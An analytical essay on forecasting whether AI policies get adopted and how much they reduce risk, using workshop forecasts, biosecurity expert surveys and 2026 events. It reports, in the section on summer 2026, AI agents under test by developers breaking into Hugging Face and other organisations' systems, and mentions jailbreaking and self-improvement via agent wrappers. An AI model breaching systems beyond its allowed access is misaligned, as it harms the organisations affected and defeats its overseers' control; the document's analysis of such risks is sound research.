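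The second forecast, a 15% chance of required reporting of large training runs by 2026, is hard to score because the published text gives no resolution criteria. On 30 October 2023, five months after the workshop's report, President Biden signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on training runs above 10^26 operations. In January 2024 his administration said that it was compelling developers to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If the forecast meant that the government would impose such a requirement at any time before 2026, it resolves as yes and the participants were too pessimistic. If it meant that a federal requirement would be in force when 2026 began, it resolves as no. The first reading is more natural, since the forecast appears in a list of policies that the government might "implement" by a given date.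 Even then, a yes could be disputed because the department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 but never made them final.

The revocation affected other forecasts too. On the day Trump took office, Metaculus (2024) annulled a question about a model trained with over 10^26 operations, although forecasters had given it a 90% chance. The question presumably relied on reports made under the order.

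A third forecast gave a 50% chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit to restraint before 2027, and it is still unresolved in the last weeks of 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls and audits but no limit on how capable a system they would build or release. The accord probably falls short if the forecast is read strictly, though the promised controls on training and deployment could count as a constraint on a looser reading.

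Other forecasters of the period were mostly right to expect little action. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) stood at 10% for a licensing requirement before 2026, and neither government introduced one. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), forecasters gave a 2.5% chance of a safety pause of all training runs above some size before 2026, and no such pause occurred. These results are weak evidence of how well people forecast the response to a shock, because they come from a period without a large one.

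### The summer of 2026

The closest thing so far to a real test began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) treats the breach as the most notable of a wave of breaches by autonomous systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

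Governments were already acting. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes the order as a sharp change of course. The review is voluntary, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that it gives officials no power to block a launch. On 12 June the US government used a binding export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a state AI bill, on 6 July.

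The main steps after OpenAI's disclosure were these:

- **23 July.** Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- **18 August.** OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic reported a narrower pause of its own at the end of the month.
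- **September.** California enacted new AI laws. In the Senate, negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September.
- **25 September.** After a summit with China, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments.
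- **29 September.** Six companies signed the White House accord. It has no enforcement mechanism.
- **30 September.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating leading AI companies.
- **4 October.** Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. By the middle of the month it was telling laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
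- **3 December.** The administration and the accord's signatories set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor for each company by 31 December and a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January.

By 4 December Congress had passed none of the three frontier bills. California's laws are binding, and the FTC can use existing law to compel testimony and documents. The accord, the June review and the companies' pauses are voluntary. If A is a new federal statute on frontier models, it has not happened so far, but if A is any public commitment by developers, it happened within weeks.

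Voluntary commitments and binding rules are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Hashim and colleagues write that one of the bills, which would require approval before a model's release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. An analyst who counts only statutes could therefore miss a real constraint, but counting every pledge would make almost any event appear to have produced a policy response.

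Separating responses from measures already under way is harder still. OpenAI's pause is the easiest to connect with the breach, because the company was reacting to its own agents. The FTC probe looks like a response, and Baker Botts links the tougher enforcement to the breaches, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, one of the three frontier bills, grew out of a draft published in June. California's governor signs many bills each September, most of them introduced months earlier. State legislatures were considering more than 1,800 AI bills by July, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026), so some state law would have followed any summer incident.

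Even the Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors introduced two days after the disclosure, fits the breach poorly. It covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, whereas the July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors may well have written much of the text before the breach. Birkland's later book *Lessons of Disaster* distinguishes between governments that learn from a disaster and governments that merely change policy while people are paying attention. A forecast of P(A | D) covers laws passed in either way, but only laws that reflect learning can be expected to reduce the risk of a repeat.

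Loosely worded questions add to these problems. One question in a 2026 contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten is whether the United States will enact an AI safety statute or executive order during the year. If the June order counts, the question resolved as yes before the breach, so the answer would not show how policy responded to it. Mantic's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026* counts an event as a warning shot only if at least two of six named organisations change direction sharply, so the developers' response is part of the condition.

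### How much one sequence can establish

P(A | D) covers many possible futures, and 2026 is only one of them, so its outcome should change a forecaster's estimate only modestly. Suppose her estimate of 25% carries as much weight as four past cases, one of which ended in a law. If a law follows the July breach, her estimate should rise to 2 out of 5, or 40%. If it becomes clear that none will pass, her estimate should fall to 1 out of 5, or 20%. The change should be smaller if the new case is not much like the old ones.

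December 2026 is also too early to record a failure to legislate. If Congress took as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, it would pass a law in December 2027. The summer's breaches aren't independent trials either, because the same Congress, president and companies responded to all of them.

Estimating what would have happened without the breach is a separate problem, and waiting won't solve it. The congressional election would have taken place anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and local opposition to data centres has little to do with escaped agents. In the autumn, a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a company suspected of diverting chips to China gave legislators another reason to act. The Commerce Department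 issued a binding rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A list of AI measures adopted after July would include this rule, although the agents' breaches probably had nothing to do with it.

The three bills did grow stronger over these months. Hashim and colleagues note that none would now override stricter state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The workshop's participants expected a warning shot to have this effect, but one would also expect it from a change of majority, an unpopular industry and more capable models. To learn more from the next incident, an analyst could fix a short list of policies and deadlines now and record forecasts for them both with and without an incident. This would prevent her from choosing the policy afterwards to fit what governments did.

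### What experts forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the most useful recent expert figures, from a survey that closed on 10 June. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030. The export-control directive came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count as such a restriction because the models were already on the market.

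Those who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action. If they are right, the September accord could make a binding law less likely.

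The survey did not ask for the probability of a restriction given an incident, but two of its other answers limit what the experts can consistently believe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and, if so, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Now suppose that a restriction were certain to follow every such event. To reach 50% overall, the chance of a restriction without one would still have to be about 41%:

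(50% − 15.5%) / 84.5% ≈ 41%

The calculation is rough, because medians from different people may be inconsistent and the deadlines differ slightly. It still suggests that the typical expert doesn't think a restriction requires a major disaster first. A smaller incident might be enough, or the discovery of a dangerous capability before release. The same figures put no useful limit on P(A | D), so the panel would have to estimate it directly.

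## Estimating the outcome under a policy

Forecasting how risk responds to policy, P(T | A) and P(T | not A), is usually harder than forecasting the policy itself. Legislatures have responded to many disasters, but AI has not yet caused the outcomes that most worry risk analysts, so nobody can count how often a policy prevented them. A forecaster can judge the probability of T under the policy directly, or estimate it without the policy and multiply by a relative risk (the probability of T with the policy divided by its probability without it). She can also break the path to T into steps and estimate how the policy would change each one, which takes the most work.

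### Judging the outcome directly

To make a direct judgement, a forecaster imagines a world with the policy and gives one number that takes into account everything that might follow. The analyst only has to write a good question, but the forecaster has to weigh the danger, the policy's effects and people's reactions to the policy at the same time.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants then forecast the same event assuming that large language models (LLMs) had reached a given capability, for thirteen capabilities in all. One was matching the best of several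 teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants were to suppose that an evaluation in early 2026 had revealed the capability, so the condition clearly preceded the outcome.

For the policy questions, participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. They said how their forecasts would change with two measures in place. The first required the most advanced models to be proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and modify them, and added safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse). Under the second, major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders.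 If D is the capability, A the measures and T the epidemic, the researchers asked for P(T | D) and P(T | D and A).

| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI equals the best virology team on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both measures in place | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers for the capability scenarios. In the scenario where 10% of non-experts could make the virus, the two measures again brought the experts' forecast close to 0.3%.

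The influenza capability raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points (1.25% − 0.3%), and the measures lower it by 0.85 points (1.25% − 0.4%), or about 89% of the increase. They reduce the total risk of 1.25% by 68%, which is a relative risk of 0.32. The 89% figure makes the measures look more effective, but calculating it this way treats the whole reduction as a cut in the risk that AI adds. Screening DNA orders would also hinder people who never use a language model, so some of the reduction probably comes out of the original 0.3%.

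That 0.3% is also an unconditional forecast, so it includes some chance that AI has the capability and is higher than the risk without it. If the experts had put that chance at 10%, the risk without the capability would be (0.3% − 10% × 1.25%) / 90%, or about 0.19%, and the measures would remove about 80% of the added risk.

A larger uncertainty comes from dividing medians that may belong to different people, since the result may describe nobody's opinion. The three forecasters below are invented, but their medians are exactly those of the study:

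| | No assumption | With the capability | With the measures too | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Forecaster 3 | 1% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| Median of each column | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 50% |

The medians in the first three columns imply that the measures remove 89% of the added risk, although two of the three forecasters put that share at only half. Using averages instead doesn't solve the problem, because the most worried forecaster tends to dominate them. The analyst should therefore calculate the share for each forecaster, then report the median and spread of those shares.

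Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. A rise from 0.3% to 0.4% a year means one more epidemic in a thousand years, and no expert has had the feedback needed to tell such numbers apart. Many people would round 0.4% to 0.5%, which would cut the share removed from 89% to 79%. The historical record doesn't help much either. If no terrorist has caused a major epidemic in 50 years, that is hard to reconcile with an annual risk above about 6%, but it fits 0.3% and 1.25% about equally well. It may be easier for a forecaster to estimate how many out of 100 such epidemics the measures would prevent, since she doesn't need to know how rare they are.

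The levels also depend on who agreed to take part. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* had a response rate of about 3%, after the researchers approached 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People who give up that much time may well be more worried than their colleagues. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.3%, but a weaker reason to distrust the proportional fall, because a worried expert and a relaxed one could agree that screening stops most attempts. However, people who care about biosecurity may also think highly of measures to improve it, in which case the estimated fall would be too large as well.

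One of the conditions had already been met by the time the results appeared. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The 0.3% is therefore no longer a sound baseline, because the experts gave it believing this capability was years away. It can't simply be replaced with the 1.5% either, because people sometimes revise a conditional forecast once the condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their figures for 2028 after a later laboratory trial.

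The institute's key findings attribute the fall to 0.4% to "anti-jailbreaking measures" and compulsory screening, but its fuller description of the policy also includes a requirement that frontier models be proprietary. This is a severe restriction that many people who favour safeguards and screening would oppose. A government that adopted the other two measures but left open models alone could not expect the same reduction, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model that runs on their own computer. The forecast covers all three measures together and doesn't separate their effects.

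### A loosely described policy

Williams and colleagues named their measures, but Saeri and colleagues barely specified the policy in their Delphi study of 272 experts, in which the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. They defined business as usual as a world in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no AI-specific mitigations. In the other scenario, organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for each scenario. The figures below are the panel's averages for the worst level, and the ratios in the last column are calculated from those averages.

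| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a more exact one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They accept that different experts may have imagined different packages. As with the loosely worded question on compute limits, the forecast averages over weak and strong versions, so a government can't tell from the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks what it would gain by passing a particular law.

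In percentage points, the largest falls were mostly in the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues offer several explanations: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or high estimates may have more room to fall. Comparing ratios removes most of that last effect, and the race between developers still stands out, with its estimate falling by more than half. Experts may think governments can stop a race by agreement, or they may have felt that a world making sensible efforts against AI risk has by definition stopped racing. In the second case, the condition would already include part of the outcome.

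The word "cost-effective" is a more serious fault of the same kind. An effort that reduced no risk would not be cost-effective, so the scenario assumes that the mitigations work. Experts who accept it can estimate only how well the mitigations work, so their forecasts can't show whether they work at all.

The format may also have encouraged experts to give different answers for the two scenarios. The same experts answered for both, and giving the same numbers twice would have seemed to imply that sensible precautions are useless. The average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, which is a remarkably narrow range for a list that includes cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental harm. The experts may believe that mitigation works about equally well for every risk, but the range would also be narrow if many of them subtracted a standard amount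 from each answer. The differences were statistically significant for every risk, but this shows only that the experts agreed on the direction.

An analyst could test for this by giving each scenario to a random half of the panel, so that no expert sees both. The estimate would be less precise, because differences between experts would no longer cancel out, and as few as 34 people rated some of the risks. An easier check is to add a third scenario with a policy that ought to make almost no difference, such as a new government website about AI. If forecasts fall by a fifth for the website, the analyst should discount the fall for the real policy.

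The business-as-usual scenario assumes that policy stays frozen, which differs from what would happen by default, and the laws and orders of 2026 have already ended that freeze. Anyone who quotes the 21.5% as the current risk is therefore using a forecast whose condition no longer holds.

### Multiplying a baseline by a relative risk

The second method separates the size of the danger from the strength of the policy:

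P(T | A) = P(T | not A) × relative risk

Different people can then estimate the two parts. A virologist may estimate how likely an epidemic is, and a customs official how many illegal shipments a screening rule would catch. The method also suits small probabilities, because forecasters have to estimate the small number only once.

The baseline has to be the risk without the policy, but most published forecasts are unconditional and already allow for some chance of its adoption. If RR is the relative risk, the correction is

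P(T | not A) = P(T) / (1 − P(A) × (1 − RR))

Suppose forecasters give T a 1% probability overall, and the policy has a 40% chance of adoption and would halve the risk. The risk is then 1% / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.25% without the policy and 0.625% with it. Halving the published 1% would give 0.5%, which counts part of the policy's benefit twice. If the policy had only a 5% chance of adoption, the correction would hardly matter.

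This could affect the biosecurity figures. The 1.25% forecast is conditional on the capability, but the institute doesn't describe it as conditional on the measures being absent. If the experts thought there was a 25% chance that governments and companies would adopt the measures anyway, the forecast without them should be about 1.5%, and the relative risk would fall from 0.32 to about 0.26.

Analysts often apply a relative risk from someone else's forecast to their own baseline, which is risky unless both baselines are small. The AI Pathways workshop put the probability of recursive self-improvement through agent wrappers at 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them, a relative risk of 0.74. A reader whose own baseline is 40% might multiply it by 0.74 and get 30%. But she could also use odds. The restrictions cut the workshop's odds from 9 to about 2, a factor of 0.23, and applying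 that factor to the odds for her baseline gives a probability of 13%. The choice depends on why her baseline is lower. If she thinks there are fewer routes to recursive self-improvement, blocking one of them should help more than the workshop estimated, and 13% may be closer. If she thinks the whole technology is less likely to arrive, 30% makes more sense.

Most of the judgement goes into the relative risk itself. An approximate way to build it is to ask what share of the danger the rule covers, how much of that share falls under firms that obey it, how often an obeyed rule works, and how many of the people it stops will find another route:

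RR = 1 − coverage × compliance × effectiveness × (1 − displacement)

Suppose a rule requires AI companies to block dangerous biology requests. Models covered by the rule account for 80% of the danger, companies responsible for 75% of that share comply, and their filters stop 90% of attempts. If 40% of the people they stop then succeed with a foreign or downloadable model, the relative risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.68. The rule therefore reduces the risk by only about a third, even though the filters are 90% effective. These figures are invented, but a forecaster who estimates relative risk directly is implicitly guessing all four. Writing them down also shows where a stronger law would help. Raising filter effectiveness from 90% to 99% would lower the relative risk from 0.68 to 0.64, while reducing the share of blocked people who succeed elsewhere from 40% to 20% would lower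 it to 0.57.

The biosecurity scenario reduces displacement by assuming that all major economies screen DNA orders. If only one country required screening, buyers could order elsewhere. But a large market sometimes sets the standard for foreign suppliers, and its law would then cover more than the text implies.

Over long periods, the policy also has to survive. A legislature can repeal a law, an agency can lose its budget, and the technique that the law regulates can go out of use. The effect is easy to work out if the annual risk is constant. Using the experts' medians for illustration, 1.25% a year adds up to 11.8% over ten years, and 0.4% a year to 3.9%. If a new government repealed the measures after four years, the ten-year risk would be

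1 − 0.996⁴ × 0.9875⁶ ≈ 8.7%

A policy in force for 40% of the decade yields about 40% of the benefit it would yield over the full decade. President Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs lasted less than fifteen months, so repeal is a serious possibility. Long-range forecasters should therefore state whether they assume the policy stays in force throughout or only that it is adopted at the start.

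### Building the outcome from steps

The third method is older than AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to a study of nuclear reactor safety published in 1975, which was the first large application of two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. Analysts put a probability on every branch and multiply along the path. With the policy in force, the probability of a path with n steps is

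P(step 1 | A) × P(step 2 | step 1, A) × … × P(step n | all earlier steps, A)

Breaking a risk into steps is useful for policy work because a law usually acts on one or two identifiable steps. A forecaster who can't say how a DNA-screening rule would change the risk of an epidemic may still be able to estimate roughly how many suspicious orders it would catch.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a model of this type for epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups. It has six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share could get past the remaining obstacles to an attack, how many would try each year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He drew the values from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting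 survey and interviews with experts.

He then changed the parameters that AI would affect. In his main scenario, AI systems add 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and help attackers plan. With no further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own values. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

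Righetti's 90% intervals are very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them. The intervals overlap a good deal, but much of the uncertainty is common to both, so the overlap doesn't imply that AI might make no difference. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack or how often one would spread. Righetti puts the chance that an attack spreads at 10% to 40% in either case, and whatever the true value is, it largely cancels when one risk estimate is divided by the other. A stepwise model can therefore support a fairly confident estimate of relative risk even when the level of risk is very uncertain, and the relative risk is often enough for choosing between policies.

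A policy enters the model the same way as a new AI capability. Suppose safeguards on models undo 80% of the risk that AI adds. The annual risk falls from 1.0% to 0.15% + 0.2 × 0.85%, or 0.32%. If DNA screening then stops half of all attempts, with or without AI, the risk falls to 0.16%. Screening alone would cut it from 1.0% to 0.5%. Both effect sizes are invented, but the calculation separates the effects of the two measures, which a single direct forecast for the package can't do.

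To combine uncertain steps, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each step from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make this the last of six stages in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first choose scenarios, break them into parameters, estimate the risk without AI, select indicators such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each parameter. They developed the method on cyberattacks and don't claim it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market, which don't follow a clear sequence of steps.

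Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier steps into account, and people who estimate the steps separately tend to forget this. Suppose 10% of attackers can defeat each of two safeguards. If the safeguards are independent, 1% of attackers get through both. But if one attacker in ten is highly skilled and beats either safeguard 70% of the time, and the rest do so about 3% of the time, each safeguard alone still fails against 10% of attackers, yet about 5% get through both. A forecaster who assumed independence would conclude that adding the second safeguard reduces the number of successful attackers by 90%, when it reduces it by about half.

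A Bayesian network, a diagram that records which steps depend on which, can represent this correctly, but it requires many probability estimates. A step that depends on three earlier yes-or-no events needs eight probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated values.

Small errors also compound. If a forecaster's estimate is 20% too low at each of six steps, the product is about a quarter of what it should be. This is a particular risk in long chains, because each extra step seems to offer another reason the disaster would not happen. Adding a step should not change the total if the other probabilities are adjusted properly, so an analyst can check the result by asking the forecaster to estimate the same outcome with fewer steps.

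The hardest problem is that a model can miss paths to the outcome. A chain gives the probability of T by one route, but P(T | A) includes all of them. Righetti says his model leaves out weapons such as anthrax and biological attacks by states, which need their own analysis. Engineers can list most of the ways a component in a nuclear plant may fail. Jackson and colleagues think the assumption that most failures can be listed fits AI poorly, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and their reasoning is opaque. A missing path makes the total in a risk forecast too low. The error is often worse in a forecast of a policy's effect, because a law that closes the modelled path may push attackers onto one that isn't in the model, and the analyst would then count the whole reduction on the modelled path as a gain.

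Because the methods fail in different ways, it helps to use two of them on the same question. Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers is below the 0.3% that the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave for human-caused epidemics of all kinds. His 1.0% is also below their 1.25%, though the AI capabilities in the two scenarios differ. This agreement is less reassuring because Righetti co-authored the larger study, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, also helped with the survey for his. A disagreement would have been more useful in some ways, because the analyst could have taken the list of steps back to the experts and asked which steps they would change.

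## Combining the forecasts into a measure of leverage

An analyst can estimate what a push for a policy would achieve by combining forecasts of its adoption and of the outcome with and without it. The calculations below take the forecasts at face value and treat the difference between P(T | A) and P(T | not A) as the policy's effect, though it may not be.

### What a better chance of adoption is worth

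The overall probability of T is an average over the worlds with the policy and the worlds without it:

P(T) = P(A) × P(T | A) + P(not A) × P(T | not A)

The AI Pathways workshop gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027. It put the chance of recursive self-improvement through agent wrappers at 67% with the restrictions and 90% without them. The implied overall probability is 0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90, or 88.4%. If a campaign raised the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, to 17%, the overall probability would fall to 86.1%. The fall of 2.3 points is the policy's leverage, which the analyst can also calculate directly:

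Leverage = change in P(A) × [P(T | not A) − P(T | A)]

The 23-point gap is the right figure for someone who can decide whether the policy passes, such as a legislator with the casting vote. The relative risk of 0.74 is the share of the risk that would remain under the policy, and readers whose baseline differs from the workshop's can apply it to their own. Leverage is the right measure for advocates and funders, who can only make the policy more likely. A funder who pays for a 10-point increase in the policy's probability can expect risk to fall by about 2.3 points. Aldred calls raising the chance of API restrictions potentially high-impact, but that depends on how far anyone could raise it, which the workshop did not estimate.

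Raising the chance of adoption by 10 points lowers the risk by 2.3 points whether the chance starts at 7% or 60%, because the formula does not depend on the starting chance. The starting chance still limits how much a campaign can change the risk. From 7%, raising the chance to 100% would lower the risk by 21.4 points, and reducing it to zero would raise the risk by 1.6 points. The starting chance probably also affects how hard it is to gain 10 points.

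A policy with a larger effect can therefore have less leverage. The workshop's package of API restrictions and export controls has a gap of 30 points, so raising its probability of adoption by 10 points would give a leverage of 3.0. If the package is harder to pass and the same campaign could add only 5 points, its leverage is 1.5, and API restrictions alone look like the better target.

That comparison is too kind to API restrictions, however. The workshop gave them a 7% chance and gave both policies together a 5% chance, so export controls are also present in five out of every seven worlds with API restrictions. The 67% is an average over those seven worlds. Since the forecast for both policies was 60%, the forecast for API restrictions without export controls has to be about 84.5%:

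5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × 84.5% = 67%

This would also explain why participants gave 67% for API restrictions but 90% for "one or neither" of the two policies. A campaign that won only API restrictions would then reduce the risk by 5.5 points instead of 23, and raising the chance of adoption by 10 points would reduce it by about half a point. The 84.5% is fragile, since it rests on rounded medians from five or six people and would be 76% if the chance of both policies were 4%. But the problem is general, because the leverage formula assumes that the extra adoption a campaign causes resembles the adoption forecasters had in mind, including any other laws they expected to come with it.

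### Joining the two stages

To include the event that may prompt the policy, the analyst applies the same average within the worlds where the event happens:

P(T | D) = P(A | D) × P(T | A, D) + P(not A | D) × P(T | not A, D)

The workshop produced two pairs of forecasts that cannot be multiplied to measure leverage, because they concern different policies. A moderate AI catastrophe raised the forecast for compute restrictions from 10% to 30%, and API restrictions lowered the forecast for self-improvement from 90% to 67%. The product of the 20-point rise and the 23-point fall is 4.6 points, but this is not the amount by which a catastrophe would lower the risk through its effect on policy. Compute restrictions limit the training of new models and would not stop an existing model from calling its own API. The deadlines also differ, with 2025 for the first policy and 2027 for the second. To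 link the two stages, the participants would have had to forecast API restrictions with and without a catastrophe, or self-improvement with and without compute restrictions.

The following case is invented to show how the full calculation works. Suppose D is a serious accident involving an AI agent, and that it triples the chance of API restrictions, to 21%. The accident also reveals that agents are more capable than people had thought. After it, forecasters put the chance of self-improvement at 75% with the restrictions and 95% without them. Then

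P(T | D) = 0.21 × 0.75 + 0.79 × 0.95 = 90.8%

The restrictions help a good deal in this case, and the accident makes them three times as likely. Yet the probability of T is higher after the accident than its overall probability of 88.4%.

A comparison with the worlds where no accident happens explains this. If the accident has a 20% chance, the other figures follow from the workshop's totals:

| Combination | Chance of the combination | Chance of T |
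|---|---|---|
| Accident, restrictions | 4.2% | 75% |
| Accident, no restrictions | 15.8% | 95% |
| No accident, restrictions | 2.8% | 55% |
| No accident, no restrictions | 77.2% | 89% |

Without the accident, the restrictions have a 3.5% chance and T has an 87.8% chance. If the accident had revealed the danger but left the politics unchanged, the chance of T would have risen by 6.5 points, to 94.3%. The political response reduces that increase by 3.5 points. The chance of restrictions after the accident would have to be about 36% to cancel the whole increase.

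### Why two forecasts of the outcome are too few

The calculation needs four forecasts of T, one for each combination of D and A. An analyst who asks only for P(T | A) and P(T | not A) assumes that the accident affects T only through the policy. Under that assumption, once she knows whether the restrictions are in force, learning whether the accident happened would not change her forecast of T.

In the invented case, this assumption gives the accident's effect the wrong sign. With the workshop's two figures, the probability of T after the accident is 0.21 × 0.67 + 0.79 × 0.90, or 85.2%, so the accident appears to make the world safer. Under the assumption, any event that makes a helpful policy more likely appears to reduce risk, however alarming the event is, so an analyst could come to favor accidents because she left out a question.

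The assumption is reasonable when the event has little to do with the technology. If D is an election that changes who chairs a Senate committee, a forecaster probably learns almost nothing from it about how dangerous AI agents are. The assumption is poor for warning shots, since people call an event a warning shot partly because they take it as evidence of danger.

The four forecasts also help an advocate decide when to act. In the table, raising the chance of adoption by 10 points lowers risk by 2.0 points after an accident and 3.4 points without one. Acting after an accident may still be better if the same effort raises the chance of adoption more then. If her effort could add 10 points after an accident but only 3 without one, it would lower risk by 2.0 points in the first case and about 1.0 in the second. But the chance of an accident is only 20%, so saving all her effort for one would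 lower risk by 0.4 points on average.

The biosecurity forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected from experts show a similar pattern. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 0.3% overall, 1.25% with the influenza capability, and 0.4% with the capability and both protective measures. If the measures had an even chance of being adopted after the capability arrived, the risk would be about 0.8%. Even if adoption were certain, the risk would still be slightly higher than the overall estimate. A government deciding whether to adopt the measures before the capability arrives would also need a forecast of the risk with the measures alone, which is not in the institute's summary.

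### The 2024 nuclear-risk study

The fullest example of a linked design is a study of nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). Williams, Karger and colleagues gave two surveys to 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, who spent a median of nine hours on them. T was an event or series of events before 2045 in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert gave it a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%.

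The first survey covered possible events by 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Participants forecast each event, then forecast T with and without it. In the second survey, they estimated how much various policies would change the risk and how likely governments were to adopt each one. They also forecast adoption if a nonprofit received $500 million to promote the policy. Funding therefore takes the place of D, and the chain runs from funding to policy to catastrophe.

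The researchers did not ask how the events in the first survey would affect the chances of the policies in the second being adopted. That link seems to matter. If a nuclear weapon went off by accident, about half of the experts would raise their forecast of a catastrophe, but roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, some because the accident could prompt action to reduce the risk.

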